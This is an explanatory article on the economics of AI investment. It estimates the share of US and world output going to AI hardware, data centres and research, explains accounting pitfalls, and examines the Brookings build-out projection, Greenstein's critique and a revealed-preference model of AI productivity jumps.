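# The share of economic output that AI-driven growth would direct into AI research and hardware

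## What the share measures and why faster growth changes it

Companies and governments are spending a growing amount of money on AI chips, the data centres that house them, power supply, and research into better models. If AI makes the economy grow much faster, that spending may take up a much larger share of economic output. Estimates of that share range from a few percent of US output, roughly the measured figure today, to a quarter or more in some economic models. Some of the spread reflects real disagreement about what AI will do, but a good deal of it comes from comparing estimates that measure different things.

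### Output, investment and capital

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the world. "Output" can mean either. A country uses its output in two broad ways, consumption and investment. Consumption covers what people use for their own benefit, such as food, rent and haircuts. Investment covers things that help to produce more later. The *NIPA Handbook* of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, defines a fixed asset as something people have produced and then use in production for more than a year, such as a server in a data centre. A family car counts as consumption even though it lasts for years, because a household bought it. Since 2013 BEA has also treated research and development as investment, so a trained AI model can enter the accounts as an asset.

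The capital stock is all the machines, buildings and other assets in use at a given time. It shrinks through depreciation, which includes physical wear and obsolescence. For example, a chip that still works loses value when a much better one comes out. The depreciation rate is the fraction of the stock lost this way each year. The stock grows only by the investment left over after replacing that loss.

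### Investment share, output share, research share

The AI investment share is yearly spending on AI hardware, buildings, power and research, divided by total yearly output. The AI output share is the part of total output that the AI sector produces. The research share is the part of the investment share that goes into improving AI software and chips.

Suppose a country produces $1,000 billion a year. Its AI firms spend $60 billion on new data centres, including chips, and $20 billion on research. They sell $240 billion of AI services and buy $20 billion of electricity and other supplies. The investment share, which includes research, is then 8%, and the research share alone is 2%. The output share counts the sales plus the $20 billion of new models that the research produced (valued at cost), minus the supplies, which other industries made. That comes to $240 billion, or 24%. Any of these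 three figures could accurately be reported as "AI's share of the economy".

The output share also depends on what the sector includes. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, picture all data centres and AI labs on an island that brings in chips, electricity and human labour. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it brings in, so it excludes chip-making. Including the chip makers would add as much as $40 billion to the sector's output in the example above, giving a share of up to 28%.

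Korinek and McKelvey estimate this "AI GDP" at about $250 billion for the United States in 2025, less than 1% of the national total. Four technology firms spent more than that on capital worldwide that year, though not all of it was for AI. So the ordering in the invented example does not always hold. A mature AI sector can produce several times what it invests, while a young one that builds ahead of its sales can invest more than it produces. The research part is the least certain. Korinek and McKelvey count about $110 billion of computing for research and training, but firms publish little about how they divide their computing capacity, and the estimate assumes an even split between research and serving customers.

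### Accounting traps

When a cloud company buys $40 billion of chips, it records capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets, and the chip maker records $40 billion of revenue. Adding the two figures counts the same purchase twice and gives $80 billion of AI spending. BEA illustrates the general problem with tyres, which appear once in the tyre plant's sales and again in the price of the finished car. Because of this duplication, the gross output of all US industries in 2012 was $29.2 trillion, while GDP was $16.3 trillion. Rented computing can also be counted twice. If a lab trains a model on rented servers, national accountants may properly record both the servers and the model as assets. But the rent repays the owner for the servers, so anyone who adds it to their purchase price when totalling the cost of the build-out over several years counts the same servers twice.

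Imported hardware counts towards a country's investment share but does not directly raise its GDP, which equals consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports, minus imports. A server assembled in Mexico and installed in Virginia raises US investment and US imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing to US GDP when it arrives. It still belongs in the investment share because an American firm had to pay for it. A country can therefore spend heavily on data centres and see a much smaller effect on growth. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that subtracting imports cut the contribution of technology investment to US growth in early 2025 from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. This difference disappears for the world as a whole, because every import is another country's export.

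Perhaps the most common mistake is to divide a company's worldwide spending by one country's GDP. Analysts often quote the capex of the "hyperscalers", the firms with the largest cloud data centres, as a percentage of GDP. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) gives a consensus forecast of roughly 3% a year for 2027 to 2029. But these firms build all over the world. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Microsoft promised only that more than half of its planned $80 billion for fiscal 2025 would go to the United States, and under BEA's rules a US-owned plant in Britain adds nothing to US GDP. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment in 2026 at around $1 trillion globally and just under $600 billion in the US, so dividing the global figure by US GDP would overstate the American share by about two thirds.

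Company capex also includes things that have little to do with AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, with warehouses and logistics making up much of the rest. But capex also leaves out some AI spending, because a firm that leases a data centre does not report the building as its own capex.

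Official statistics cannot yet show what share of output goes to AI investment. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) observe that BEA's detailed tables contain no category solely for AI. According to the IMF (2026), firms also often book training costs as running expenses, in which case they are not counted as investment. Any figure for the AI investment share is therefore an estimate built from broader categories, and careful estimates can differ depending on whether they include research or power plants.

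### The arithmetic that links growth to the share

Next year's capital stock equals this year's stock, minus depreciation, plus investment. For the stock to grow by some percentage, investment has to cover that growth and the depreciation as well. If a stock worth $100 loses $5 a year and its owners want $103 next year, they must invest $8. Dividing by yearly output gives the identity behind most estimates of the share:

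investment share = (growth rate of the stock + depreciation rate) × (stock ÷ yearly output)

Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, derive the same relation, with its terms rearranged, for an economy on a steady growth path. They treat 3% growth and 5% depreciation as reasonable values. One can apply the relation to the entire capital stock or to AI hardware alone, but the result for hardware leaves out research spending, which has to be added separately.

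| Stock | Growth of stock | Depreciation | Stock ÷ yearly output | Share of output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capital | 3% | 5% | 3 | 24% |
| All capital | 30% | 5% | 3 | 105% |
| All capital | 30% | 5% | 0.69 | 24% |
| AI hardware | 30% | 25% | 0.10 | 5.5% |
| AI hardware | 100% | 25% | 0.10 | 12.5% |

The top row resembles a rich economy today. The row below it changes only growth, which rises to 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth". The economy would then have to invest 105% of its output, which is impossible even if people consumed nothing. Steady growth at that pace therefore requires a lower ratio of capital to output. If people went on investing 24%, the ratio would have to fall from 3 to about 0.69. Each dollar of capital would then have to support more than four times as much output a year as it does now, which saving more cannot achieve.

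AI hardware is different because the stock starts small. If it is worth a tenth of yearly output, doubling it within a year costs 10% of output for new capacity and 2.5% to replace what wears out or becomes obsolete. An economy could manage that large expense, but repeating it would be harder. If output grew by 30% a year, the hardware would be worth about 15% of output after the first doubling, so a second doubling would take 19% of output and a third about 30%.

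Falling chip prices soften this. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US compute, the capacity for training and running AI models, grew by 214% in 2025 while spending on it grew by 142%, which means a dollar bought roughly 30% more compute than the year before. The value of the stock can then grow much more slowly than the amount of computing it does. (One has to be consistent. If the growth rate refers to physical computing capacity, the depreciation rate should leave out the loss of value from cheaper new chips, or the price fall enters twice.)

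The identity holds whatever people believe about AI, so forecasting with it also requires a theory of how fast the stock will grow and how much output it will support.

### Why AI could raise growth at all

Ordinary growth is limited because investment can add machines but not workers. In a common textbook formula, where labour accounts for 70% of production and machines for 30%, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 23%. Each additional machine adds less than the last because it has fewer workers to go with it. Doubling the workforce as well would double output.

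AI that can do human work would remove the brake, because its owners can accumulate it like any other machine. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) roughly estimate the effect in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They start from the formula above, let AI systems fill the place of workers, and assume no further technological progress. They estimate that a digital worker costs about $15,000, based on the price of hardware and a best guess of the human brain's computing rate (10^15 operations a second). At that cost, output grows by more than 30% a year as long as the economy invests at least 20% of it, as Western countries have done in the past.

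The result fits the identity, since with depreciation small enough to ignore, 20% investment and 30% growth imply a total stock of machines and digital workers worth about two thirds of a year's output. The ratio can fall that far because a $15,000 machine that replaces a worker produces a lot for its price. Growth in this model is fastest when 70% of investment goes into digital workers, which would put AI investment at around 14% of output. However, the calculation assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain and that depreciation is far below 30% a year. The second assumption is doubtful for AI chips, and faster depreciation would raise the required investment. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, citing regulation and possible shortages of land and energy among the reasons for doubt.

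How much AI raises output and investment also depends on whether it can replace people in nearly all work or only in part of it. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If one unit of compute and one unit of human work together produce one unit of output, and compute then grows a hundredfold while human work stays fixed, the result depends heavily on this elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, under the standard formula with equal weights, output rises about thirtyfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output does not quite double, and no amount of compute could take it past double, because the work only humans can do becomes the bottleneck. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) notes that growth driven by capital typically requires an elasticity above 1. The investment share should also be larger when substitution is easier. At an elasticity of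 2, compute ends up earning about 91% of all income, which gives investors a strong reason to build more of it, compared with about 1% at an elasticity of 0.5.

Research offers another route to faster growth. According to semi-endogenous growth theory, research drives technological progress, but new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy which implies that permanently doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. Steady progress therefore needs ever more research effort, and as long as humans do the research, population growth limits how fast that effort can grow. If AI can do research, higher output can fund more AI researchers, whose work raises output again. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition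 under which this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Growth then keeps accelerating, which is a stronger claim than growth at a constant 30%.

These two routes affect the investment share differently over time. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) calculates the best rate of AI investment in DICE-AI, a model of the economy and the climate that includes AI. If AI only speeds up research, the best rate generally falls over time, because each additional dollar of research yields less. If AI only automates tasks, the rate generally rises, because the payoff from automation arrives gradually and grows. With both effects included, the rate falls at first and rises later.

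## The US data-centre build-out: the share today and a projection to 2032

In 2026 the United States is investing between 1.2% and 1.9% of its GDP in AI data centres and the equipment inside them. Estimates nearer 2.5% include data centres in other countries or computers that have little to do with AI. One projection puts average investment for 2025 to 2032 at 3.63% of GDP, which would exceed every earlier infrastructure boom in American history.

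### Measuring the current share

Company accounts are the quickest source for today's share. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the whole year totals $720–740 billion, which is 2.3% of US GDP (about $32 trillion). Annualising the third quarter's spending gives 2.6%.

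The research group Epoch AI attributes about 70% of the hyperscalers' worldwide spending to the US, which lowers the share of GDP from 2.3% to 1.6%. This figure still includes Amazon's warehouses and leaves out spending by everyone else who builds data centres. The spending left out is growing because AI labs have begun to build on a large scale themselves. Goldman Sachs's estimate of US AI investment in 2026 avoids both problems in principle. It is just under $600 billion, or slightly under 1.9% of GDP.

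National accounts give another estimate, based on spending by all US businesses. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, adds up business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells (the buildings without the computers). The total reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. But it includes office laptops and phone networks, and the same categories averaged 1.3% of GDP from 2009 to 2024, before most of the boom. Subtracting that average leaves about 1.2% of GDP as a rough estimate of what AI has added.

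Epoch AI makes a similar but more careful subtraction. It extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending as a share of GDP to the present and attributes anything above the trend to AI. It then adds all data-centre construction, which the Census Bureau reports separately. The official category for networking equipment mixes data-centre switches with ordinary telecoms gear, so Epoch AI builds its own estimate from the sales and market share of Arista, a switch maker, and adds a type of Nvidia switch that falls outside Arista's market. As a check, it compares the rise in computer spending with imports of AI chips and with Nvidia's sales to American customers, and finds that they move closely together.

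A trend method understates the AI figure if firms are cutting back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, and overstates it if ordinary computer spending has also picked up. Klein (2025), in *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, argued that the official statistics also probably miss some of the investment by the five largest builders. That would help explain why 1.2% is so far below the 1.9% from Goldman Sachs. Most of the difference comes from what each method subtracts, so I would not read it as a dispute about how many data centres exist.

 

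The Goldman Sachs figure of around $1 trillion for world AI investment is about 0.8% of gross world product, which is roughly $120 trillion. This is less than half the US share. Neither the US nor the world investment figures include researchers' pay.

Part of the recent rise reflects higher prices. Korinek and McKelvey found that a dollar bought more compute in 2025 than the year before. But in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) notes that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for years. A shortage of chips and memory can raise the investment share without adding computing capacity.

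### Subtracting imports

Estimates that subtract imports measure the effect on GDP growth rather than the investment share, and they are far lower because most of the equipment is imported. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted about as much from GDP growth as investment in computers and software added, so the direct net contribution was close to zero.

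Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports a more dramatic figure from analysts, who calculated that AI-related imports cut US growth by about 1.5 percentage points in that quarter. This figure is misleading on its own because it leaves out the investment that the imports made possible. The quarter was also unusual, with buyers rushing to import equipment before a 15% tariff on some silicon products took effect on 4 December, and chips, computers and telecoms gear making up 28% of all US imports.

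Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulated the build-out with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. In that simulation, the build-out alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, although AI investment is as much as 1.9% of GDP. Including the accompanying stock-market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, doubles the effect to 0.6%. Furman leaves out any productivity gains from AI and cautions that the result comes from a single model.

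### A shift between kinds of investment

McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* finds that total private productive investment in the US stayed flat as a share of GDP in the three years after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, even though data-centre investment tripled and technology investment as a whole grew by 50%. Many kinds of investment outside technology, software and research fell relative to GDP, which offset the increase.

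An economy can raise its AI investment share by saving more, borrowing from abroad, or building less of everything else. Up to 2025, the United States mostly built less of everything else. It is less clear whether AI caused that decline. Baker describes one way it could have, through a shortage of construction workers. Businesses in several parts of the country report that they cannot find these workers, and investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. But he also mentions deportations as a reason for the shortage. Higher interest rates hurt construction too, and economists disagree about how much AI borrowing has raised them.

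McKinsey's comparison also ends before the surge of 2026. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first official estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, with computers and related equipment up 37.4%. Housing investment was still falling, by 3.3%, but business investment was growing much faster than GDP, so the total may no longer be flat.

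### From one campus to 3.63% of GDP

The most detailed projection of the American build-out is *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper by an economist at Columbia Business School. It starts with the cost of a single AI training campus that draws 200 megawatts (MW) of power.

Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of that power, which leaves about 167 MW for computing. An Nvidia GB300 rack, a cabinet of 72 AI chips, draws roughly 142 kilowatts, so the campus can run about 1,170 racks. At around $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion. Networking, storage and other computing equipment bring the IT total to $5.6 billion. The building and its cooling and electrical systems cost another $2.2 billion, and extra power infrastructure costs $0.4 billion.

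| Part of a 200 MW campus | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | $5.6 billion | 68% |
| Data-centre facility | $2.2 billion | 27% |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | 5% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | 100% |

Five such campuses make a gigawatt (GW), so a gigawatt costs $41 billion. The power item covers things such as substations, transmission upgrades and grid connections. At $2 million per megawatt, it leaves little room for new power stations, so any that are needed would add to the cost.

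The next step is to estimate how many gigawatts firms will build. Developers have announced far more than they will finish. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that in the paper's capacity model, 183 GW of a total of about 527 GW enters service between 2025 and 2032, another 117 GW enters service later (the paper's main text says 118), and 227 GW never does.

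Multiplying 183 GW by $41 billion gives $7.5 trillion, $2.8 trillion less than the paper's total of $10.3 trillion. Part of the difference comes from rising costs, which increase by about 4% a year according to 许, in *史上最大投资潮*, a Chinese news report on a podcast interview with Van Nieuwerburgh. The rest is money that developers spend before 2032 on campuses that open afterwards. If the typical gigawatt is paid for around 2029, rising costs lift the $7.5 trillion to roughly $8.8 trillion. The remaining $1.5 trillion would then be early spending on the later campuses, about a quarter of their full cost. This split is a rough reconstruction, but it shows that the total is consistent with its parts.

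Spending $10.3 trillion over eight years averages $1.29 trillion a year, or 3.63% of an average GDP of about $35.5 trillion. That GDP figure is consistent with an economy of roughly $31 trillion in 2025 that grows by 4% a year, including inflation.

Changing the growth rate has little effect on the result. Van Nieuwerburgh said in the interview that 5% growth would lower the share to about 3.5%, and that even strong AI-driven growth of 4% a year after inflation would lower it only to about 3%. (With 3% inflation added, the arithmetic above gives closer to 3.3%.) Faster growth lowers the share here because the number of gigawatts is fixed in advance. In economic models meant to explain AI investment, faster growth gives firms a reason to build more, so the share can rise.

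The projection depends most on how much of the pipeline developers finish by 2032, which could vary widely. Each 10 GW more or less changes total spending by at least $410 billion, or about 0.14% of GDP a year. If developers completed half as much capacity as assumed, the share would fall to about 1.8%. The share is equally sensitive to the cost per gigawatt, but that cost is less uncertain. If computer prices rose for a year at the recent 13.1% rate, a campus would cost about 9% more.

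Earlier and later versions of the paper confirm how sensitive the total is. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft multiplied 200 GW by $41 billion and spread the resulting $8.2 trillion over eight years to get 2.8% of GDP. An October revision has 188 GW completed by 2032, at a cost of nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP. Its completed capacity is slightly higher than in the September version but its total is more than $1 trillion lower, so the change must come from costs or from spending on later projects.

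Spending could stay high after the campuses were finished, because their equipment would need replacing. At current prices, the IT equipment in 183 GW of data centres would cost about $5.1 trillion. At the 25% depreciation rate from the previous section's table, keeping it up to date would cost nearly $1.3 trillion a year, around 3% of GDP in 2032. The cost would be lower if chips became cheaper or the equipment were used for longer.

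### Earlier investment booms

Van Nieuwerburgh compares the projected share with five earlier American build-outs. The estimates changed a good deal between March and September:

| Build-out | Average share of GDP, September version | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | 0.66% | not included |
| Railways | 2.24% (1870–1890) | 2.4% (1865–1890) |
| Electrification | 0.5% | 1.1% (1905–1925) |
| Interstate highways | 1.1% | 1.6% (1956–1973) |
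| Telecoms and fibre | 1.10% (1996–2003) | 0.8% (1996–2003) |
| AI scenario | 3.63% (2025–2032) | 2.8% (2025–2032) |

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also took far smaller shares of GDP than the AI scenario would. Annual spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of GDP. NASA's whole budget peaked at about 0.8% during the Apollo years, and Apollo itself took about half of that.

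The AI scenario is the highest in both versions, but the figures in the table are not fully comparable. EconoTimes reports that Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledged in an interview on 8 October that the historical figures were compiled on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock. The closest counterpart to rolling stock in a data centre is arguably the IT equipment, which makes up two thirds of the cost. Excluding it would cut the AI scenario's average to about 1.15% of GDP, around half the railway figure. Adding trains to the railway figure would be a better way to make the two comparable, and might narrow the gap considerably.

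Another difference is that the earlier shares measure past spending, while most of the AI figure is projected. American AI investment, at up to 1.9% in 2026, already exceeds the averages for highways and telecoms, but not the average for railways.

### Greenstein's objection

In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, the economist Shane Greenstein (2026) objects to treating the projection as a forecast, though he accepts that it is reasonable to ask how firms could finance a build-out of this size. The capacity model describes what would happen under a set of assumptions. A forecast would have to estimate what is likely given prices, bottlenecks, politics and competitors' reactions, and attach probabilities to the outcomes. The distinction matters because officials rely on forecasts when they approve transmission lines, power plants and tax breaks. Greenstein thinks that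 nearly 3% of GDP is unlikely, since it would require a massive redirection of materials and labour, but he considers half of the October figure, or 1.6%, plausible.

Van Nieuwerburgh does not appear to have answered the critique publicly. His October remarks about the historical figures came before it and concern a different point. The capacity model already assumes that 227 GW will never be finished, so it would be unfair to say that it assumes developers will finish everything they announce.

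Spending data allow a rough test of both positions. US AI investment in 2025 and 2026 probably totals about $1 trillion. The table shows how much investment would have to follow in the six years from 2027 to 2032, assuming GDP grows by 4% a year.

| Total for 2025–2032 | Needed per year, 2027–2032 | Share of GDP, 2027–2032 |
|---|---|---|
| $10.3 trillion (September version) | $1.55 trillion | 4.2% |
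| $9 trillion (October version) | $1.33 trillion | 3.6% |
| $4.5 trillion (half of October) | $0.58 trillion | 1.6% |

The September scenario requires spending to average more than two and a half times its 2026 level for six years. At a steady rate, spending would have to grow by about 28% a year and would reach around 6.5% of GDP in 2032. That is a very high share, but the growth rate is not unusual for this industry. The capital expenditure of the five largest builders (the four above plus Oracle) grew by about a third a year between 2020 and 2025, and has grown faster since.

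Greenstein's half, by contrast, implies that dollar spending stays near its 2026 level for six more years. That could happen if the boom cools, but it is more pessimistic than "half" suggests. The consensus forecast that Slok reported falls in between, with hyperscaler capex at roughly 3% of US GDP in 2027–2029. Counting 70% of that spending as American gives about 2.1% of GDP.

Construction data look less favourable to the scenario. Richter's *Construction Spending on Data Centers, Factories, Powerplants, and Office Buildings* reports a Census Bureau figure of $41 billion for data-centre construction in 2025. Completing 183 GW in eight years means building 23 GW a year. At $11 billion per gigawatt, the facilities alone would cost about $250 billion annually, six times the 2025 figure. The real gap would be smaller if the Census category excludes some cooling and electrical equipment, as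 it may. Even so, an industry that already struggles to find workers would have to expand data-centre construction several times over.

On balance, the data support Greenstein's point that 3.63% should not be treated as the expected outcome. They give less support to 1.6% as the alternative, unless spending stops growing soon.

### What financing would have to allow

Until recently the largest technology firms could pay for their data centres out of the money their businesses brought in. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capital expenditure by the five largest builders will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and surpass their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Even if all of that year's cash flow went into American data centres, it would cover only about half of the $1.55 trillion needed each year from 2027 in the September scenario. The rest would have to come from growth in their profits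 or from outside investors.

The build-out already draws on outside financing. *Financing the AI Buildout* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside financing will cover more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' computing between 2025 and 2028, including about $800 billion of private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks or the bond market). *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, also describes a shift from cash flow to debt as the source of funding. It rates the risks to financial stability as moderate but says the boom depends on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations.

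Meta's Hyperion data centre illustrates how the new arrangements work. Meta sold 80% of the project to outside investors, and a separate company set up for the purpose borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion. Meta rents the site on a series of four-year leases, and if it declines to renew, it has to make a payment that protects the lenders against a fall in the site's value. Because Meta owns only a minority, the debt stays off its balance sheet. (The project's $30 billion for 2 GW is well below $41 billion per gigawatt, but close to the cost of buildings and power without the chips.)

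When loans cover 90% of a project, a 10% fall in its value wipes out the owners' stake, and further losses fall on the lenders. According to 许, such structures have already issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, and banks hold around half of it. The build-out could continue at the projected pace only if lenders kept accepting these terms for equipment that may be obsolete within a few years.

### What power and chip supply would have to allow

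A campus that draws 200 MW around the clock uses as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. By that measure, 183 GW would match about 156 million households, more than the country has. Using that much power would take more than a million racks, holding about 77 million current AI chips.

Other estimates of what the grid can support are lower. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* cites project-level data suggesting that more than 80 GW of data-centre capacity could come online in the United States by 2030. Reaching 183 GW would then require around 100 GW more in 2031 and 2032. At $41 billion per gigawatt, 80 GW spread over 2025–2030 would cost about 1.6% of GDP a year, the same as Greenstein's half, excluding spending on campuses that open later.

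Chip supply could also limit the build-out. The consultancy LEI (2025) found that projections of US data-centre power demand implied more chips than the world's chip makers could supply, given demand from other countries. It took this as evidence that developers request more grid connections than they intend to use. Chip makers have had time to expand since then, but rising computer prices suggest that supply is still tight.

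The federal energy regulator approved a reform on 18 June that aims to cut the wait for a grid connection from several years to about 90 days, according to AEI's *AI Infrastructure Is a New Asset Class*. But the regulator cannot build power plants or speed up permits for new transmission lines.

The price of electricity is unlikely to stop firms from building data centres. Carnegie Endowment researchers estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data centre more than $500 million over its life, so its owner should be willing to pay at least double the usual US power price to open a year sooner. Firms will therefore tend to wait for power or generate their own before they give up on a project, and shortages would mostly delay spending. Microsoft has already lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Similar delays across the industry would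 move gigawatts of capacity from before 2032 to after it and lower the average share for the period, even if firms eventually built everything in the scenario.

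## What company spending implies about AI's future share of output

The Brookings projection starts from planned data centres and leaves open how much AI would have to earn to pay for them. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from that question. They take the capital expenditure of the five largest builders, assume that these firms expect to get their money back, and calculate how much more productive AI must have become for the spending to make sense. Economists call this approach revealed preference, because it infers people's beliefs from their choices. (Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School. Her brother and co-author Jonathan works at the investment firm Point72.)

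The inferred gain implies that AI would account for 8% of output by about 2030, or up to 39% if AI makes two further gains of the same size. The paper doesn't give investment shares for these outcomes, but its parameters imply roughly 2%, 4% or 8% of GDP. Only the 2% figure rests mainly on spending data.

### A model with sudden jumps

The model economy has two sectors, AI and everything else. In each of them,

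output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

Doubling productivity raises output by 59% if capital stays the same, and doubling both productivity and capital doubles output. There is no separate term for workers, so "productivity" also reflects how much labour the sector has. AI productivity is usually constant but occasionally jumps, while productivity in the rest of the economy never changes.

AI firms keep adding capital until the last dollar only just pays for itself. Investors require a return of 15% a year and AI hardware loses 25% of its value a year, so each extra dollar of capital has to bring in 40 cents a year. Every addition earns less than the one before, which means there is a best amount to hold:

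optimal AI capital = productivity × ((1/3) ÷ 0.40)^(3/2)

The second factor stays the same when productivity jumps, so the best amount of capital grows in proportion to productivity. After a jump, firms have far too little hardware and rush to build more. How much they build indicates how large they think the jump was. The 15% cancels out of this comparison if investors required the same return before and after the jump.

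### From $2,452 billion to a factor of 2.7

The five firms (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) spent $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023. Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as a normal year, in which investment only replaced what wore out. At 25% annual depreciation, spending $155 billion a year maintains a capital stock of $620 billion.

Spending then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Adding a forecast of $755 billion for 2026 and an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027 gives a total of $2,452 billion. Suppose productivity jumped by a factor *x* just before 2024. In the first year firms raise their stock from $620 billion to *x* times that amount, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock:

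2,452 = 620 × (*x* − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × *x*

*x* = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

Newer spending figures barely change this. The four largest firms now plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, compared with $690 billion in the paper, and Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion from them in 2027, against $985 billion. Using his numbers raises the factor from 2.69 to 2.74.

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter stressed that the 2.7 applies to AI capital and not to the whole economy, which she thought some readers had misunderstood. It is also larger than the productivity gain in the usual sense, which is the 93% rise in AI output with capital unchanged. Since AI initially produces about 3% of output in the model, GDP rises by about 3% at once and by 5% after firms have added the extra hardware. The authors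 contrast the 5% with Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. But his figure excludes the effect of extra capital, so the fairer comparison is with the 3%, which is still about four times his estimate.

### Two coin flips

The spending data end in 2027. After that, the model includes two possible further jumps, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% probability and the same size as the first. This leads to three scenarios, called moderate, transformative and singularity. The last two rows of the table follow from the paper's parameters.

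| | Before 2024 | No further jump | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | – | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| AI capital | $0.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $12.8 trillion |
| AI output per year | $0.7 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $5.5 trillion | $14.8 trillion |
| AI output share | 3% | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| GDP gain from AI | – | 5% | 20% | 58% |
| AI investment per year | $155 billion | $441 billion | $1,186 billion | $3,192 billion |
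| Investment ÷ AI output | 21% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| AI investment share | 0.6% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 8.4% |

Investment is about a fifth of AI output in every column. Capital earns a third of the sector's output in this model, so if each dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents, the sector must produce $1.20 of output per dollar of capital. Replacing what wears out costs 25 cents, or 21% of that output. The small chance of more jumps after 2030 leads firms to hold slightly more capital, which raises the share to 22%. An AI sector that produces 39% of GDP therefore needs to invest only about 8% of GDP to maintain itself. These shares cover only capital expenditure, so research salaries would be additional.

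In the scenario without further jumps, investment falls from $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion a year, or from 3.4% of GDP to 1.7%, even though the firms were right about AI. In that case, most of today's spending pays for a one-off expansion. Chip makers would experience the end of it as a bust, and Jessica Wachter agreed in the interview that it would look like a disappointment.

After 2030 the chance of a jump drops to 4% a year. Wachter and Wachter derive that figure from share prices, which in May 2026 implied that dividends would grow by about 7% a year after inflation. A 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump gives the AI sector the same average growth. The hardware stock must also grow by 7% a year on average, which raises investment to around 27% of AI output and the three investment shares to about 2%, 5% and 11%. AI's expected share of output in 2050 is 20% if no jump came in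 2029 or 2030, and 57% if two did. Outcomes vary widely around these averages, and 44% of the simulated paths contain no jump after 2030.

### The surge while firms build

The share of output going to AI can be far higher during the build-up. In 2028 firms know that a jump may come the next year, and that they can profit from it immediately only with hardware that is already running. That alone raises the optimal amount of capital by 78%, and firms invest $1.7 trillion before any jump has happened.

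If the jump comes in 2029, the optimal hardware stock rises from $3.0 trillion to $8.0 trillion. With no limit on construction speed, firms would invest $5.8 trillion that year, about a fifth of the model's GDP and more than the AI sector's entire output. If neither jump comes, investment drops to $741 billion in 2029 and turns negative in 2030, as firms sell off hardware.

The paper attributes these swings to leaving out construction delays. In its main version, firms close only a third of the gap each year from 2029, so investment in the year of a jump is about $2.4 trillion, or nearly 9% of GDP. The one-third rate is an assumption. A standard model of adjustment costs predicts that investment would leap at first and then decline, whereas actual spending has accelerated every year since 2023.

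Under the model, the Brookings scenario makes sense only if firms expect more than one further breakthrough. Its finished campuses would cost $7.5 trillion, well above the $4.7 trillion of capital that one further breakthrough would justify.

### Where the 50% comes from

Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that a coin flip is the best way to model a situation where nobody knows. The paper also cites forecasts with a wide spread, such as the median date of about 2028 for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus.

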